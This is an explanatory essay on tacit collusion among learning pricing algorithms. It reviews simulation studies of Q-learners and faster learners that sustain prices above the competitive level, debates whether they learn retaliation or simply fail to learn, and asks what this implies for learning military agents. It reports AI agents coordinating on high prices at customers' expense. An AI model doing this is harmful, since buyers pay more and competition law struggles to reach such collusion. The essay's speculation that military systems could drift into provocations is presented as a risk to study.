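# Tacit collusion among pricing algorithms as evidence about learning military agents

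## Price competition, learning agents and outcomes nobody chose

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers keep their prices above the competitive level without agreeing to or communicating. Economists have long studied it among human managers, and they now also study it among computer programs, because many firms use software to set prices and some of that software learns by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs of this kind compete in a simulated market, and the programs came to charge high prices although nobody had told them to cooperate. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the programs learned to punish rivals that cut their prices, while others think prices were high because the programs failed to learn how to compete.

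The dispute matters beyond competition policy. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) lists collusion among the risks of interacting AI agents, and notes that firms can now hand their pricing to learning agents, including ones built on large language models, that repeatedly meet the same competitors on one platform. Armed forces may field learning systems too, and the systems of two hostile states would also meet repeatedly. It is hard to tell whether findings about pricing agents apply to military ones, and answering that requires a little game theory and a close look at one learning method.

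### Two sellers and two reference prices

In a repeated pricing game, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time each round. Each firm then sees what the other charged. A lower price draws buyers away from the rival but earns less on each sale.

Two prices serve as benchmarks in this game. The competitive price, which game theorists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium, is the price at which neither seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would set to maximize their combined profit. Sellers earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, at their customers' expense.

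The simulated market that most of the later experiments share gives these landmarks definite values. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, set it out as follows. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and seller *i*, charging price pᵢ, sells the quantity

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The two exponential terms in the denominator represent the appeal of the two products, and the final 1 represents the buyer's option to buy neither. A seller that cuts its price gains customers smoothly, some from the rival and some who would have bought nothing. Because undercutting the rival does not win the whole market, competition does not push the price all the way down to cost. The competitive price in this market is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925.

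Researchers need a way to report where between these landmarks a pair of sellers ends up, and the collusion index does that:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means competitive pricing, and an index of 1 means sellers price as one monopolist would. An average price of 1.775 gives (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.67. The index falls below 0 if the average price is under the competitive level and rises above 1 if it is over the monopoly level.

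Calvano and his co-authors built their measure in the same way but from profits, and the two versions give different values for the same behaviour. If both sellers charge 1.775 in the market above, each earns about 0.322 a round, against 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The profit version is then about 0.87, while the price version is 0.67. The values differ because profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly level, so sellers can charge well below the monopoly price and still earn most of the monopoly profit. A profit measure can also mislead when prices climb far beyond the monopoly price, because buyers leave, profits collapse and the market looks competitive on that measure alone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) guards against this by putting such runs in a separate category. "Collusion index", without further qualification, means the price version.

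### Undercutting, retaliation and patience

A smaller example shows why high prices are hard to hold in one round and easier to hold over many. Let each seller choose only between a high and a low price, with these profits per round:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A charges low** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

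If B charges the high price, A earns 10 by matching it and 14 by undercutting. If B charges the low price, A earns 6 by matching it and only 2 by staying high. The low price is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. If the sellers meet only once, both charge the low price and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both charged the high price. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

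Suppose the two sellers compete repeatedly, with no known last round, and each follows a rule called a grim trigger. Under this rule, a seller charges the high price as long as both have always done so, and charges the low price forever after either one has charged it. Whether the threat of permanently low prices works depends on how much the sellers care about later profits. Economists measure this with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a profit of 1 in the next round. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, relates δ to the interest rate per round, R, through δ = 1/(1 + R), so an interest rate of 5 percent gives a discount factor of about 0.95.

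A seller that keeps to the high price earns 10 in every round, which is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns 14 once and 6 in every round after that, which is worth

14 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, which reduces to δ ≥ 0.5. The undercutter gains 4 today and loses 4 in each later round, and the discounted later losses add up to today's gain when δ = 0.5. With δ = 0.6, keeping the high price is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 23. With δ = 0.4, the values are about 16.7 and 18, so the threat doesn't deter undercutting.

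A grim trigger is a type of retaliation rule, a strategy that responds to a rival's departure from a pattern in a way that makes departing unprofitable. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that such a rule has to meet two conditions. The loss it inflicts must outweigh what the undercutter gained, and the retaliating firm must find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Without the second condition, the threat may be empty, because carrying it out could hurt the firm that made it. The grim trigger's permanent low prices meet this condition because a seller that expects its rival to charge a low price can do no better than charge a low price itself.

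The strength of the threat depends on market conditions. For n sellers with identical products and equal costs, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a minimum discount factor for collusion of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and about 0.67 for three. Each additional firm reduces every firm's share of the high-price profit and increases the gain from undercutting. They also find that collusion is easier where firms interact often, can see each other's prices, and are protected from new competitors by barriers to entry.

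### Many equilibria and no guide to which

The threat in the example sustains high prices but does not make them inevitable. Two sellers who both charge low prices in every round, whatever happened before, are also in equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing its own strategy alone. So the same two firms, with the same costs and customers, can stay indefinitely at either 10 each or 6 each.

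The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state its classical form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to is the average outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game. In the example, a seller can always secure 6 by charging low. Patient sellers could therefore sustain 10 each, an average of 8 each by taking turns at undercutting, or averages of 11 for A and 8 for B if A undercuts every fourth round and B does not retaliate.

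Besides cooperation, the theorem allows equilibria that leave every player worse off than one-shot play. These can arise in the many games where the others can push a player below what it would get from a single round of ordinary competition. Each player conforms because the others would treat it still worse if it deviated.

The argument requires an open-ended future. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, the sellers have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The sellers must also be patient enough. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin work through, no cooperation is possible in equilibrium when the discount factor is below one half, and many new equilibria appear at once when it reaches one half.

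Theory identifies the collusive equilibria that an industry could have but, as Ivaldi and colleagues note, does not predict which one, if any, will emerge. Human managers might settle on one by talking, but antitrust law usually forbids explicit agreements, the ordinary cartels, which involve communication and a common commitment. Tacit collusion can produce the same prices with no contact between the firms, which is why Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" would be the better term for lawyers. Software makes the legal problem harder. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) argues that when software chooses pricing rules without human intervention, the resulting collusion does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price-fixing.

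Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every price above the competitive level as collusion. For convenience, this section uses "tacit collusion" more broadly, for any prices above that level among rivals who have neither agreed nor communicated, because this leaves open whether a punishment scheme sustains them.

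### How a pricing program learns

The sellers in the theory know the payoffs and reason about each other, but a learning program can do neither at the start. Most simulations of algorithmic pricing use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues chose it because computer scientists use it widely and because a few parameters with a clear economic meaning describe it completely. However, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that the method is especially common in real pricing.

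The estimates sit in a table. In the standard simulation a situation consists of the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and since the program may answer each of them with any of the 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round the program revises one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

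Here s is the situation the program was in and a is the price it charged, so Q(s, a) is its estimate of what that price is worth in that situation. The profit it just earned is π. The new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for that situation, over all the prices a′ the program could charge next. The discount factor δ is the same as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new evidence shifts the old estimate.

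In the small example, let δ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. Both sellers charged high last time, and program A's estimate for now charging low is 70. A charges low and earns 14. In the new situation, where A was low and B was high, A's best estimate is 80. The term in brackets is therefore 14 + 0.9 × 80 = 86, and the revised entry is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 86 = 71.6. Every other entry stays the same. If the estimate for charging high is 90, A will go back to the high price and keep preferring it until repeated tries raise the estimate for the low price above the estimate for the high one. Whether they would do so depends on B, because the value of the new situation depends largely on how B responds to the cut.

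A program that always took the highest estimate would never learn what the other prices yield. It therefore makes an occasional random choice, which researchers call exploration. Calvano and colleagues let the probability of such a choice fade over time according to

ε = e^(−βt)

where t counts the rounds and β fixes the speed of the decline. With β at one hundred-thousandth, every choice is random at the outset, about 37 percent are still random after 100,000 rounds, and fewer than 1 percent are after 500,000. The fading has a purpose, since random prices cost money and disturb the rival's learning too. It also has a consequence. Once exploration is over, the program no longer tries prices that look inferior, and its estimates for them stay wherever they happened to be. For the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, random choice alone brings the program to each entry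 only about twenty times in the whole run.

A single Q-learner in a fixed environment is mathematically guaranteed to learn the best policy if it keeps trying every action often enough. The guarantee requires that the same action in the same situation always have the same probability of each outcome. A second learner breaks that condition. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner among other agents faces a fixed environment if the others hold their behaviour constant, but not if they are also learning.

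In the small example, B explores at first and charges high half the time. Against this rival, A earns an average of 10 a round by charging low and 6 by charging high, so the low price looks much better. If B later settles into charging high as long as A does, and low for a while after any cut, what A learned early on is out of date. B has the same problem with A, because each program changes its behaviour as it learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore warn that two Q-learners are not guaranteed to settle into stable behaviour, or to have learned best replies to each other if they do, so researchers have to run the simulation to find out.

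### Coming to rest without being in equilibrium

In practice, the pricing programs usually do stop changing their behavior. A settled outcome is the pattern learning agents stop at, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Settled outcomes are easy to mistake for equilibria because, when two agents have stopped changing, it looks as though neither has a reason to change.

In the small example, with δ at 0.9, two sellers that both follow the grim trigger charge high in every round and earn 10 each. So do two sellers that charge high in every situation, even after the rival has undercut, a strategy that *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) calls naive collusion. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell the two pairs apart. Only the first pair is in equilibrium, because a seller in it that undercut would lose more than it gained. In the second pair, either seller could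 switch to the low price and collect 14 in every round for as long as the other kept charging high, and prices stay high only because neither has tried this.

Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learners can reach such a resting point if they explore for a limited time and start with a table full of zeros. With some positive probability, both programs happen to charge the high price throughout the exploration phase. Since that price has earned something and every untried price still has a value of zero, they keep charging it forever. The probability of this path may be tiny, and the proof gives only a lower bound on how often high prices take hold. The same argument shows that the programs can settle on the competitive price. The sellers' long-run prices therefore depend on which prices they happened to try while exploring. The folk theorem leaves open which outcome they reach, so chance during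 learning decides it, and the result may not be an equilibrium.

Studies disagree about how often simulated pricing agents end in equilibrium, and the answer varies with the test. In the setting they study most closely, Calvano and colleagues count about half of their sessions as equilibria along the path the programs follow. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, switched learning off, and calculated each agent's most profitable plan over the whole future against its partner's fixed behaviour. In 1,023 of the pairs, at least one agent could have done better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, which is weaker than equilibrium in the strict sense. Each side's expectations are correct about what happens, but its expectations about what would happen otherwise are untested.

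The difference would matter a great deal if the agents were weapons. Two hostile states whose learning systems meet repeatedly at sea or along a border are in a mixed-motive game, because each would like an advantage but neither may want a war. The systems might settle into mutual restraint or into repeated attacks and provocations, without any designer having chosen either outcome. Restraint that rests on a retaliation rule would give an adversary a reason not to test it, whereas restraint that lasts only because neither side has yet tried anything else could end the first time one does.

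## The view that pricing agents learn to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues argue that pricing programs learn a retaliation rule on their own and that this rule keeps their prices high. They reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained in this way because high prices that came from bad learning would be unlikely to last. A firm would soon drop a program that kept passing up easy profits, but it would keep one that priced high while serving it well.

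### A thousand sessions for every setting

The experiment uses the two-seller market and the Q-learning programs from the previous section. The 15 prices are evenly spaced from about 1.43 to about 1.97, so a program can price slightly below the competitive level or slightly above the monopoly level. Each program remembers one round and has a discount factor of 0.95. At the start, Calvano and colleagues fill each program's table with the payoffs a seller would earn against a rival that prices at random, because the rival does so at first.

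That leaves two settings, the learning rate α and the speed β at which exploration fades. The researchers tried 100 values of each and ran 1,000 sessions for every combination. They then looked closely at the combination with α at 0.15 and β at four millionths. At that β, about two thirds of the programs' choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 14 percent after 500,000.

A session counted as finished once neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 rounds when exploration was brief and several million when it was long.

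Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by profit gain, the profit version of the collusion index. Across all settings, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent, and in the setting they examined most closely it was 85 percent. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level and rarely reached the monopoly level. In 28 percent of the sessions, both programs charged the same constant price, and in 37 percent they held constant but different prices. In the rest, they moved through a repeating cycle of prices, usually two rounds long.

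### A forced price cut, round by round

Either explanation could account for the high prices, so the researchers forced one program in the finished sessions to cut its price for a single round. They then let it set its own prices again and recorded what both programs did.

When a pair settles at 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, each seller earns about 0.322 a round by the demand formula. In the first round, the researchers make one program charge the price that maximizes that round's profit against 1.78, which is about 1.62 on this grid. Its profit rises to about 0.354, while the rival's falls to about 0.238.

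In the second round both programs follow their learned tables again. The rival drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The program that was forced to cut lowers its price further, to just above its rival's, and each seller now earns about 0.25. Both prices then climb back, and in most cases the episode ends after five to seven rounds.

The price cutter gained about 0.03 from the forced cut and lost about 0.07 in the second round alone, so it was behind even before any losses during the slow climb. Calvano and colleagues put its total loss at 3 to 4 percent of discounted profit. The rival's reaction made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of sessions in this setting.

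They give three reasons for calling this punishment. First, when one program is forced to price slightly below the usual level, both programs price well below that forced price in the next round before recovering. A system that was simply returning to its resting point would have no reason to move further away first, whereas a punishment has to be large enough to deter. Second, when the program that made the cut regains control, it prices low even though its rival's last price was still high, which the researchers take as a sign that it anticipates the rival's response. Third, across the settings, the programs earned more where the rival's answering cut was deeper, with a correlation of 0.76.

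The punishment is milder than a grim trigger, which retaliates permanently. Prices stay well above the competitive level even in the worst round, and cooperation always resumes. Calvano and colleagues never saw a grim trigger emerge. They explain that only a rule that returns to cooperation can last when programs explore, because exploring programs sooner or later undercut each other by accident. Permanent retaliation would then keep both at low prices until further accidents restored cooperation.

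Beyond this, the learned rules have little in common. Each program's rule is a list of 225 responses, and the responses to unusual prices vary so much between sessions that the researchers found no typical rule to describe. But in 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from any of the 225 possible price pairs.

The pattern is well established. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote their own version of the experiment and forced the same kind of price cut in 1,024 trained pairs. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of them, both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso nevertheless reject the conclusion that the programs had learned to punish.

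### Whether the programs could have done better

A forced price cut tests only one departure from the usual price. To check for equilibrium, Calvano and colleagues held one program's final pricing rule fixed, calculated the true long-run value of every price the other program could charge against it, and compared the best prices with those the other program had learned to charge. They did this for both programs in each session.

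In the setting they studied most closely, both programs were playing best replies along the path of play in 50.5 percent of sessions. The share was about two thirds among pairs that had settled into constant prices, 29 percent among those in two-round cycles and under 3 percent among those in longer cycles. It was also much lower when the programs had explored little.

For the other half, the researchers argue that the programs came close to their best replies. On average a program lost 0.2 percent of its long-run payoff by not playing the best one, and the average loss never exceeded 1.2 percent in any setting they tried. In many cases the price grid was too coarse to include the ideal price, and a program chose the price just above it when the price just below would have earned slightly more. They conclude that even a clever opponent could gain very little by exploiting a program that had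 finished learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reaches a very different count, as the previous section described.

The programs do less well in situations they seldom encounter. A stricter standard, called subgame perfection, requires each program's response to be a best reply after every possible history, including those that never occur in normal play. The programs almost never met this standard. Calvano and colleagues do not find this surprising for agents that learn purely by trial and error, and the average loss over all situations was still below 2 percent. But punishment is itself a response to an unusual situation, so the weakness affects the part of the rule that is supposed to provide deterrence.

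### Harder markets

Economists expect collusion to be harder when there are more sellers, when sellers differ from each other, or when demand is uncertain. Calvano and colleagues changed these features one at a time and kept the learning settings the same.

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
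| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, smaller swings | 80% |
| Random demand, larger swings | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Some of the decline comes from the learning problem and has little to do with incentives. A third seller enlarges each table from 3,375 entries to around 50,000, so the same amount of exploration tries each entry less often. When three programs explored for longer, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent. Punishments were also harsher and longer with more sellers. Early laboratory experiments with human sellers often found tacit collusion in pairs, rarely among three and almost never among four, although some later experiments found more.

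Unequal costs change how the sellers divide the profit. The sellers would earn the most together if the lower-cost one sold more and the higher-cost one sold less, but they have no way to compensate each other afterwards. The programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion, which somewhat reduced their combined profit. Calvano and colleagues therefore think that unequal costs change the terms on which the programs coordinate without making coordination much harder.

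The unstable market, in which one seller came and went at random and stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, weakened the evidence for retaliation the most. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Profits were still far above the competitive level, even though there was much weaker evidence of the retaliation that is supposed to sustain high prices. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested each complication separately, so the effect of combining several is unknown.

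### When sellers cannot see each other, or move in turn

All these programs can see exactly what their rivals charged. A retaliation rule seems to need that information, since a seller has to know when to retaliate. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, took it away. They used a market in which two sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines a single price:

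price = d − (q₁ + q₂)

The demand level d is 290 or 310 with equal probability in each round, and production costs nothing. In a single round of competition, each seller would produce 100 units, while a pair maximizing joint profit would produce 75 each. The programs choose among 15 output levels from 70 to 105 and receive only the last market price as input.

A seller that produced 75 and observes a price of 140 can't tell whether its rival cooperated or cheated. The rival may have cooperated by also producing 75 while demand was low, since 290 − 150 = 140. Or it may have cheated by producing 95 while demand was high, since 310 − 170 = 140.

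The programs still settled on restricted output, with an average profit gain of 76 percent. Their rules, averaged over 1,000 sessions, resemble a strategy that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984, in which a low price, whatever its cause, sets off a temporary price war. The war has to follow weak demand as well as cheating, because otherwise a seller could cheat and blame the low price on weak demand.

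Green and Porter's firms remember when a price war began, so they know when to end it. These programs store only the last price, so they cannot track how long a price war has lasted. Calzolari and colleagues found that the programs instead vary the strength of their response. The lower the last price, the more each program produces, but it produces slightly less than would keep the price that low. The price therefore rises a little, which leads to a milder response in the next round, and the punishment fades until output returns to its usual level.

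To isolate the effect of hidden output, they compared four versions of the market. Random demand reduced the profit gain from 84 to 80 percent when the programs could see each other's output, and from 90 to 76 percent when they could see only the price. From the difference between these reductions, they estimate that poor information lowers the gain by about 9 percentage points. With larger swings in demand, the estimate rose to about 17 points, but the gain was still 72 percent.

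The result could also depend on the timing of moves. In the 2020 experiment both sellers set their prices simultaneously, which competing programs may rarely do in practice. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns instead, so that each responds to its rival's current price. When the programs had few prices to choose from, they often reached collusive equilibria sustained by rewards and punishments. Klein did not need to give the programs a memory of their own past prices, which kept the learning problem small.

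The more prices were available, the more often the programs ended in cycles instead. The sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumped to a high price and the descent began again. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles and have observed similar ones in petrol retailing. Average prices in the cycles were above the competitive level, but Klein finds that the cycles are generally not equilibria. His study therefore supports the retaliation view when sellers have few prices to choose from and weakens it when they have many. Calvano and colleagues also question the turn-taking model because it commits each seller to its price while the other moves. This may make coordination easier, and real pricing software can change a price almost at once.

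### Telling genuine from spurious collusion

If retaliation holds prices up, prices should fall when retaliation is impossible or pointless. Calvano and colleagues tested this in their 2020 experiment. They removed the programs' memory, so that no program could respond to a price cut, and the profit gain almost disappeared. When they instead made the programs less patient, with a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was only 16 percent. Part of that came from the grid of available prices, since two sellers charging the lowest price on the grid above the competitive one would already show a gain of about 12 percent.

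In simulations published in 2022, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that some Q-learners charged high prices even when they had no memory or gave no weight to future profit. Those programs could not have been deterring each other, which suggested that the programs in the earlier work might also have charged high prices by mistake.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied with an experiment designed to distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. They call collusion genuine when sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation, and spurious when sellers do so only because they miss chances to earn more. Calvano and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how the programs explored.

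The programs in their own 2020 study explored by choosing prices at random. Those of Asker and his co-authors explored through optimistic starting values: every estimate in a program's table starts far above anything the program could earn. Whenever the program tries a price, it earns less than estimated, and the estimate for that price falls. Another price then has the highest estimate, so the program tries that one. This continues until the estimates are realistic, without the program ever choosing at random.

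For the comparison, Calvano and colleagues used a simpler market in which the two products are identical. Each unit costs 1, and customers buy from the cheaper seller as long as its price does not exceed 2. Competition should therefore drive the price down to the lowest available level above cost, about 1.07 on their grid of 15 prices. They ran 1,000 simulations for each case:

- Without memory, the programs that explored at random almost always settled at 1.07 and never ended more than one step above it. The programs with optimistic starting values settled at prices well above cost.
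- With a memory of one round but almost no patience, the result was the same. Random exploration led to competitive prices and optimistic starting values led to high ones.
- With memory and enough patience, the programs that explored at random reached more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

The 2023 paper then repeated the forced price cut. The rival punished the cut when random exploration had produced the high prices, but not when they had come from optimistic starting values in programs that lacked memory or patience. The paper therefore accepts that spurious collusion exists, but attributes it mainly to exploration through optimistic starting values. Programs that update many estimates at once should also be less prone to it.

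The test is good evidence against the sceptical explanation that random exploration left the programs unable to discover undercutting. If it had, the programs without memory would have failed to discover it too, and they did not. The test is weaker evidence that any particular pair has learned an effective deterrent. Retaliation needs memory and patience to work, but they also enlarge the table and change what the programs learn. A pair might therefore need both to reach high prices and still leave one program able to profit by deviating. Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that their programs also respond to a rival's price increase with a price war.

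### Faster learners

The other common objection is that learning takes too long. If a round lasted an hour, a million rounds would take more than a century. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, that firms could train programs in simulation first, and that faster methods exist. Q-learning is slow because it updates one entry at a time, so what it learns about a price of 1.54 doesn't carry over to 1.58.

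In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tried soft actor-critic, a faster method, in the same market. It replaces the table with neural networks, so a single observation also changes the program's estimates for nearby prices. One network estimates the value of each price, and another uses those estimates to choose prices. The program can charge any price in the range, and it learns to vary its prices more in situations where it has learned little and less where it has already found a good strategy. Each program observes only market prices and its own profit.

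Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, some pairs were charging high prices and punishing cuts. That is about a twentieth of the rounds Q-learning needs, but at one round an hour it would still take about six years. In the runs where punishment worked, the rival responded to a forced cut with one round of low prices, and then both programs raised their prices in small steps, matching each other. Frick shows one pair in detail that could settle at either of two price levels. It returned to its high prices after a small cut but ended near the competitive price after a large one.

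The faster programs were less reliable. Across 100 runs with two sellers, profit gains ranged from about 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30, far below the Q-learners' 85 percent. Frick forced each program in turn to undercut, and the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests. In the rest, the rival punished the cut too weakly or kept its price high. With three sellers, the average gain was about 25 percent, and undercutting was unprofitable in about 30 percent of sessions.

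Frick notes that the profitable cuts usually brought in only hundredths of a percent, but that figure is an average over 100 rounds. A cut that raised one round's profit by 5 percent and went unpunished would appear as 0.05 percent. The 36 percent also needs careful reading, because 41 percent of the cuts already failed to pay after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller near the competitive price has little to gain by undercutting, whether or not its rival retaliates, so the share that passes is an upper limit on the share that collude through punishment. The study shows that faster programs can learn to retaliate in the standard market, but most of the time they did not learn to do it well enough to deter a cut. Frick also notes that firms are less likely to adopt programs that often fail to settle.

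## The view that high prices are a failure of learning

Many economists doubt that learned threats keep these prices high. They think prices are high because learning stops before the programs correct some wrong estimates. A Q-learner revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price, and the profit it earns depends on what its rival charges in the same round. Two programs can therefore both underestimate the value of undercutting, which keeps prices high without any threat.

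### Learning only from the price charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, studied pricing programs in a market where retaliation cannot occur. The programs store no past prices and give no weight to future profit, so they can neither respond to a price cut nor take a rival's response into account. Two sellers use them to price identical products that cost 2 to make, choosing among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. Buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 10 and buy it from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. The monopoly price is 10, and the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, because the gaps between available prices leave two equilibria.

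Each program keeps one estimate per price and always charges the price with the highest estimate. Every estimate starts at a random number between 10 and 20, above the 8 that a monopolist would earn. The programs therefore explore through optimistic starting values, which Calvano and colleagues later blamed for spurious collusion.

In one version of the experiment, a program updates only its profit estimate for the price it just charged. The new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the profit it just earned. Across 100 runs, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. In another version, a program is given its rival's price, its own cost and the demand, so it can calculate what each of the 100 prices would have earned in that round and update all 100 estimates. Every run of this version ended at 2.13, after about 105 rounds. The first version took up to 4,600 rounds.

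Asker and colleagues follow one run in which the programs learned only from the price they charged. Prices settled at 8.89 in round 1,645, where each program earned half of 8.89 − 2, or about 3.45. A program that undercut by one step, to 8.79, would have won the whole market and earned 6.79. Neither did, because its estimate of the profit at 8.79 had fallen below 3.45. Earlier in the run, a program that tried a price while its rival was cheaper earned nothing and lowered its estimate for that price by a tenth. Once both programs charged 8.89 and the shared profit was higher than every other estimate, neither tried another price again. The programs had matched each other's price 22 times before this condition held. It holds more easily at a high price, because each program then earns more from sharing the market.

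A little economic knowledge removes most of the effect. In another version, the programs are given only the rule that buyers never buy more at a higher price. A program that sells nothing at 5 would therefore also have sold nothing at 6, so it lowers its estimates for both prices. The median final price in these runs was 2.13 and the highest was 3.84.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) varied the number of sellers in a longer companion study, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*. When programs learned only from their own price, all 1,000 runs with two sellers ended with prices above the competitive level. The share was about 72 percent with three sellers, 20 percent with four, and 0.1 percent with ten. The study also added random exploration for 10,000 rounds. The median price fell as the programs explored more, but was still 4.15 when about 40 percent of choices were random at the end of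 that period.

This last result is some evidence against the claim that optimistic starting values are mainly to blame. In the runs with the most exploration, the programs tried every price at least 48 times. After 48 updates, the starting value makes up less than 1 percent of an estimate, yet prices still ended at about twice the competitive level. However, Asker and colleagues stopped exploration abruptly, which may have left the programs with poor estimates. Calvano and colleagues instead let exploration fade over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

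Programs that remember past prices and value future profit may not price competitively even if they calculate what other prices would have earned. A program can work out this round's profit from a price it did not charge, but it can't observe how its rival would have responded afterwards. Asker and colleagues again find prices above the competitive level in this setting, although much lower ones than when programs learn only from their own price. They attribute part of the increase to incentives like those of a trigger strategy. They also compare these programs with ones that cannot remember prices, and conclude that much of the increase has nothing to do with punishment.

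### Errors that move together

The programs in that experiment settle on one price. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a related failure, which they call spontaneous coupling, in which prices keep moving but repeatedly return to the high level. Each program explores independently, but its profit depends on both prices, so the two programs' estimation errors rise and fall together. As a result, the programs charge identical prices too often.

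The two-price example, with payoffs of 10, 6, 14 and 2, shows how this works. Suppose that programs A and B have no memory, ignore future profit, and give each new profit a weight of 0.1. Each starts with an estimate of 10.00 for the high price and 9.80 for the low price. In round 1, A happens to explore and charges the low price. After that, each program charges the price with the higher estimate.

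| Round | A charges | B charges | Profits (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards (high, low) | B's estimates afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high | 14, 2 | 10.00, 10.22 | 9.20, 9.80 |
| 2 | low | low | 6, 6 | 10.00, 9.80 | 9.20, 9.42 |
| 3 | high | low | 2, 14 | 9.20, 9.80 | 9.20, 9.88 |
| 4 | low | low | 6, 6 | 9.20, 9.42 | 9.20, 9.49 |
| 5 | low | low | 6, 6 | 9.20, 9.08 | 9.20, 9.14 |
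| 6 | high | high | 10, 10 | 9.28, 9.08 | 9.28, 9.14 |

A's successful cut raises its estimate for the low price, and the loss this causes B lowers B's estimate for the high price. Both programs then charge the low price, earn only 6, and lower their estimates for it. Their estimates for the high price barely change, because neither program is charging it. After round 5 the high price has the higher estimate in both tables, and the programs raise their prices together. The estimates for the high price then climb back towards 10, until random cuts have earned 14 often enough to put the low price ahead and start another episode.

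The high price earns only 2 against a rival that keeps its price low, but the programs never learn this because each one experiences it just once before the other raises its price too.

The episode would end differently if the programs could calculate what the price they didn't choose would have earned. The low price earns 4 more than the high price whatever the rival does, since 14 is 4 more than 10 and 6 is 4 more than 2. If a program updated both estimates every round, the low price would start 0.20 behind. After one round it would be ahead by 0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × 4 = 0.22, and its lead would then grow towards 4. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if a program learns about all its actions at the same speed, and one action is best whatever the others do, the program learns to choose that action.

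More exploration has a similar effect because it evens out how often the programs learn about each price. Banchio and Mantegazza derive the amount needed for a family of games in which two players can each put 2 dollars into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual player, but both do better if both contribute. The critical exploration rate is

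1 − √((2 − g)/g)

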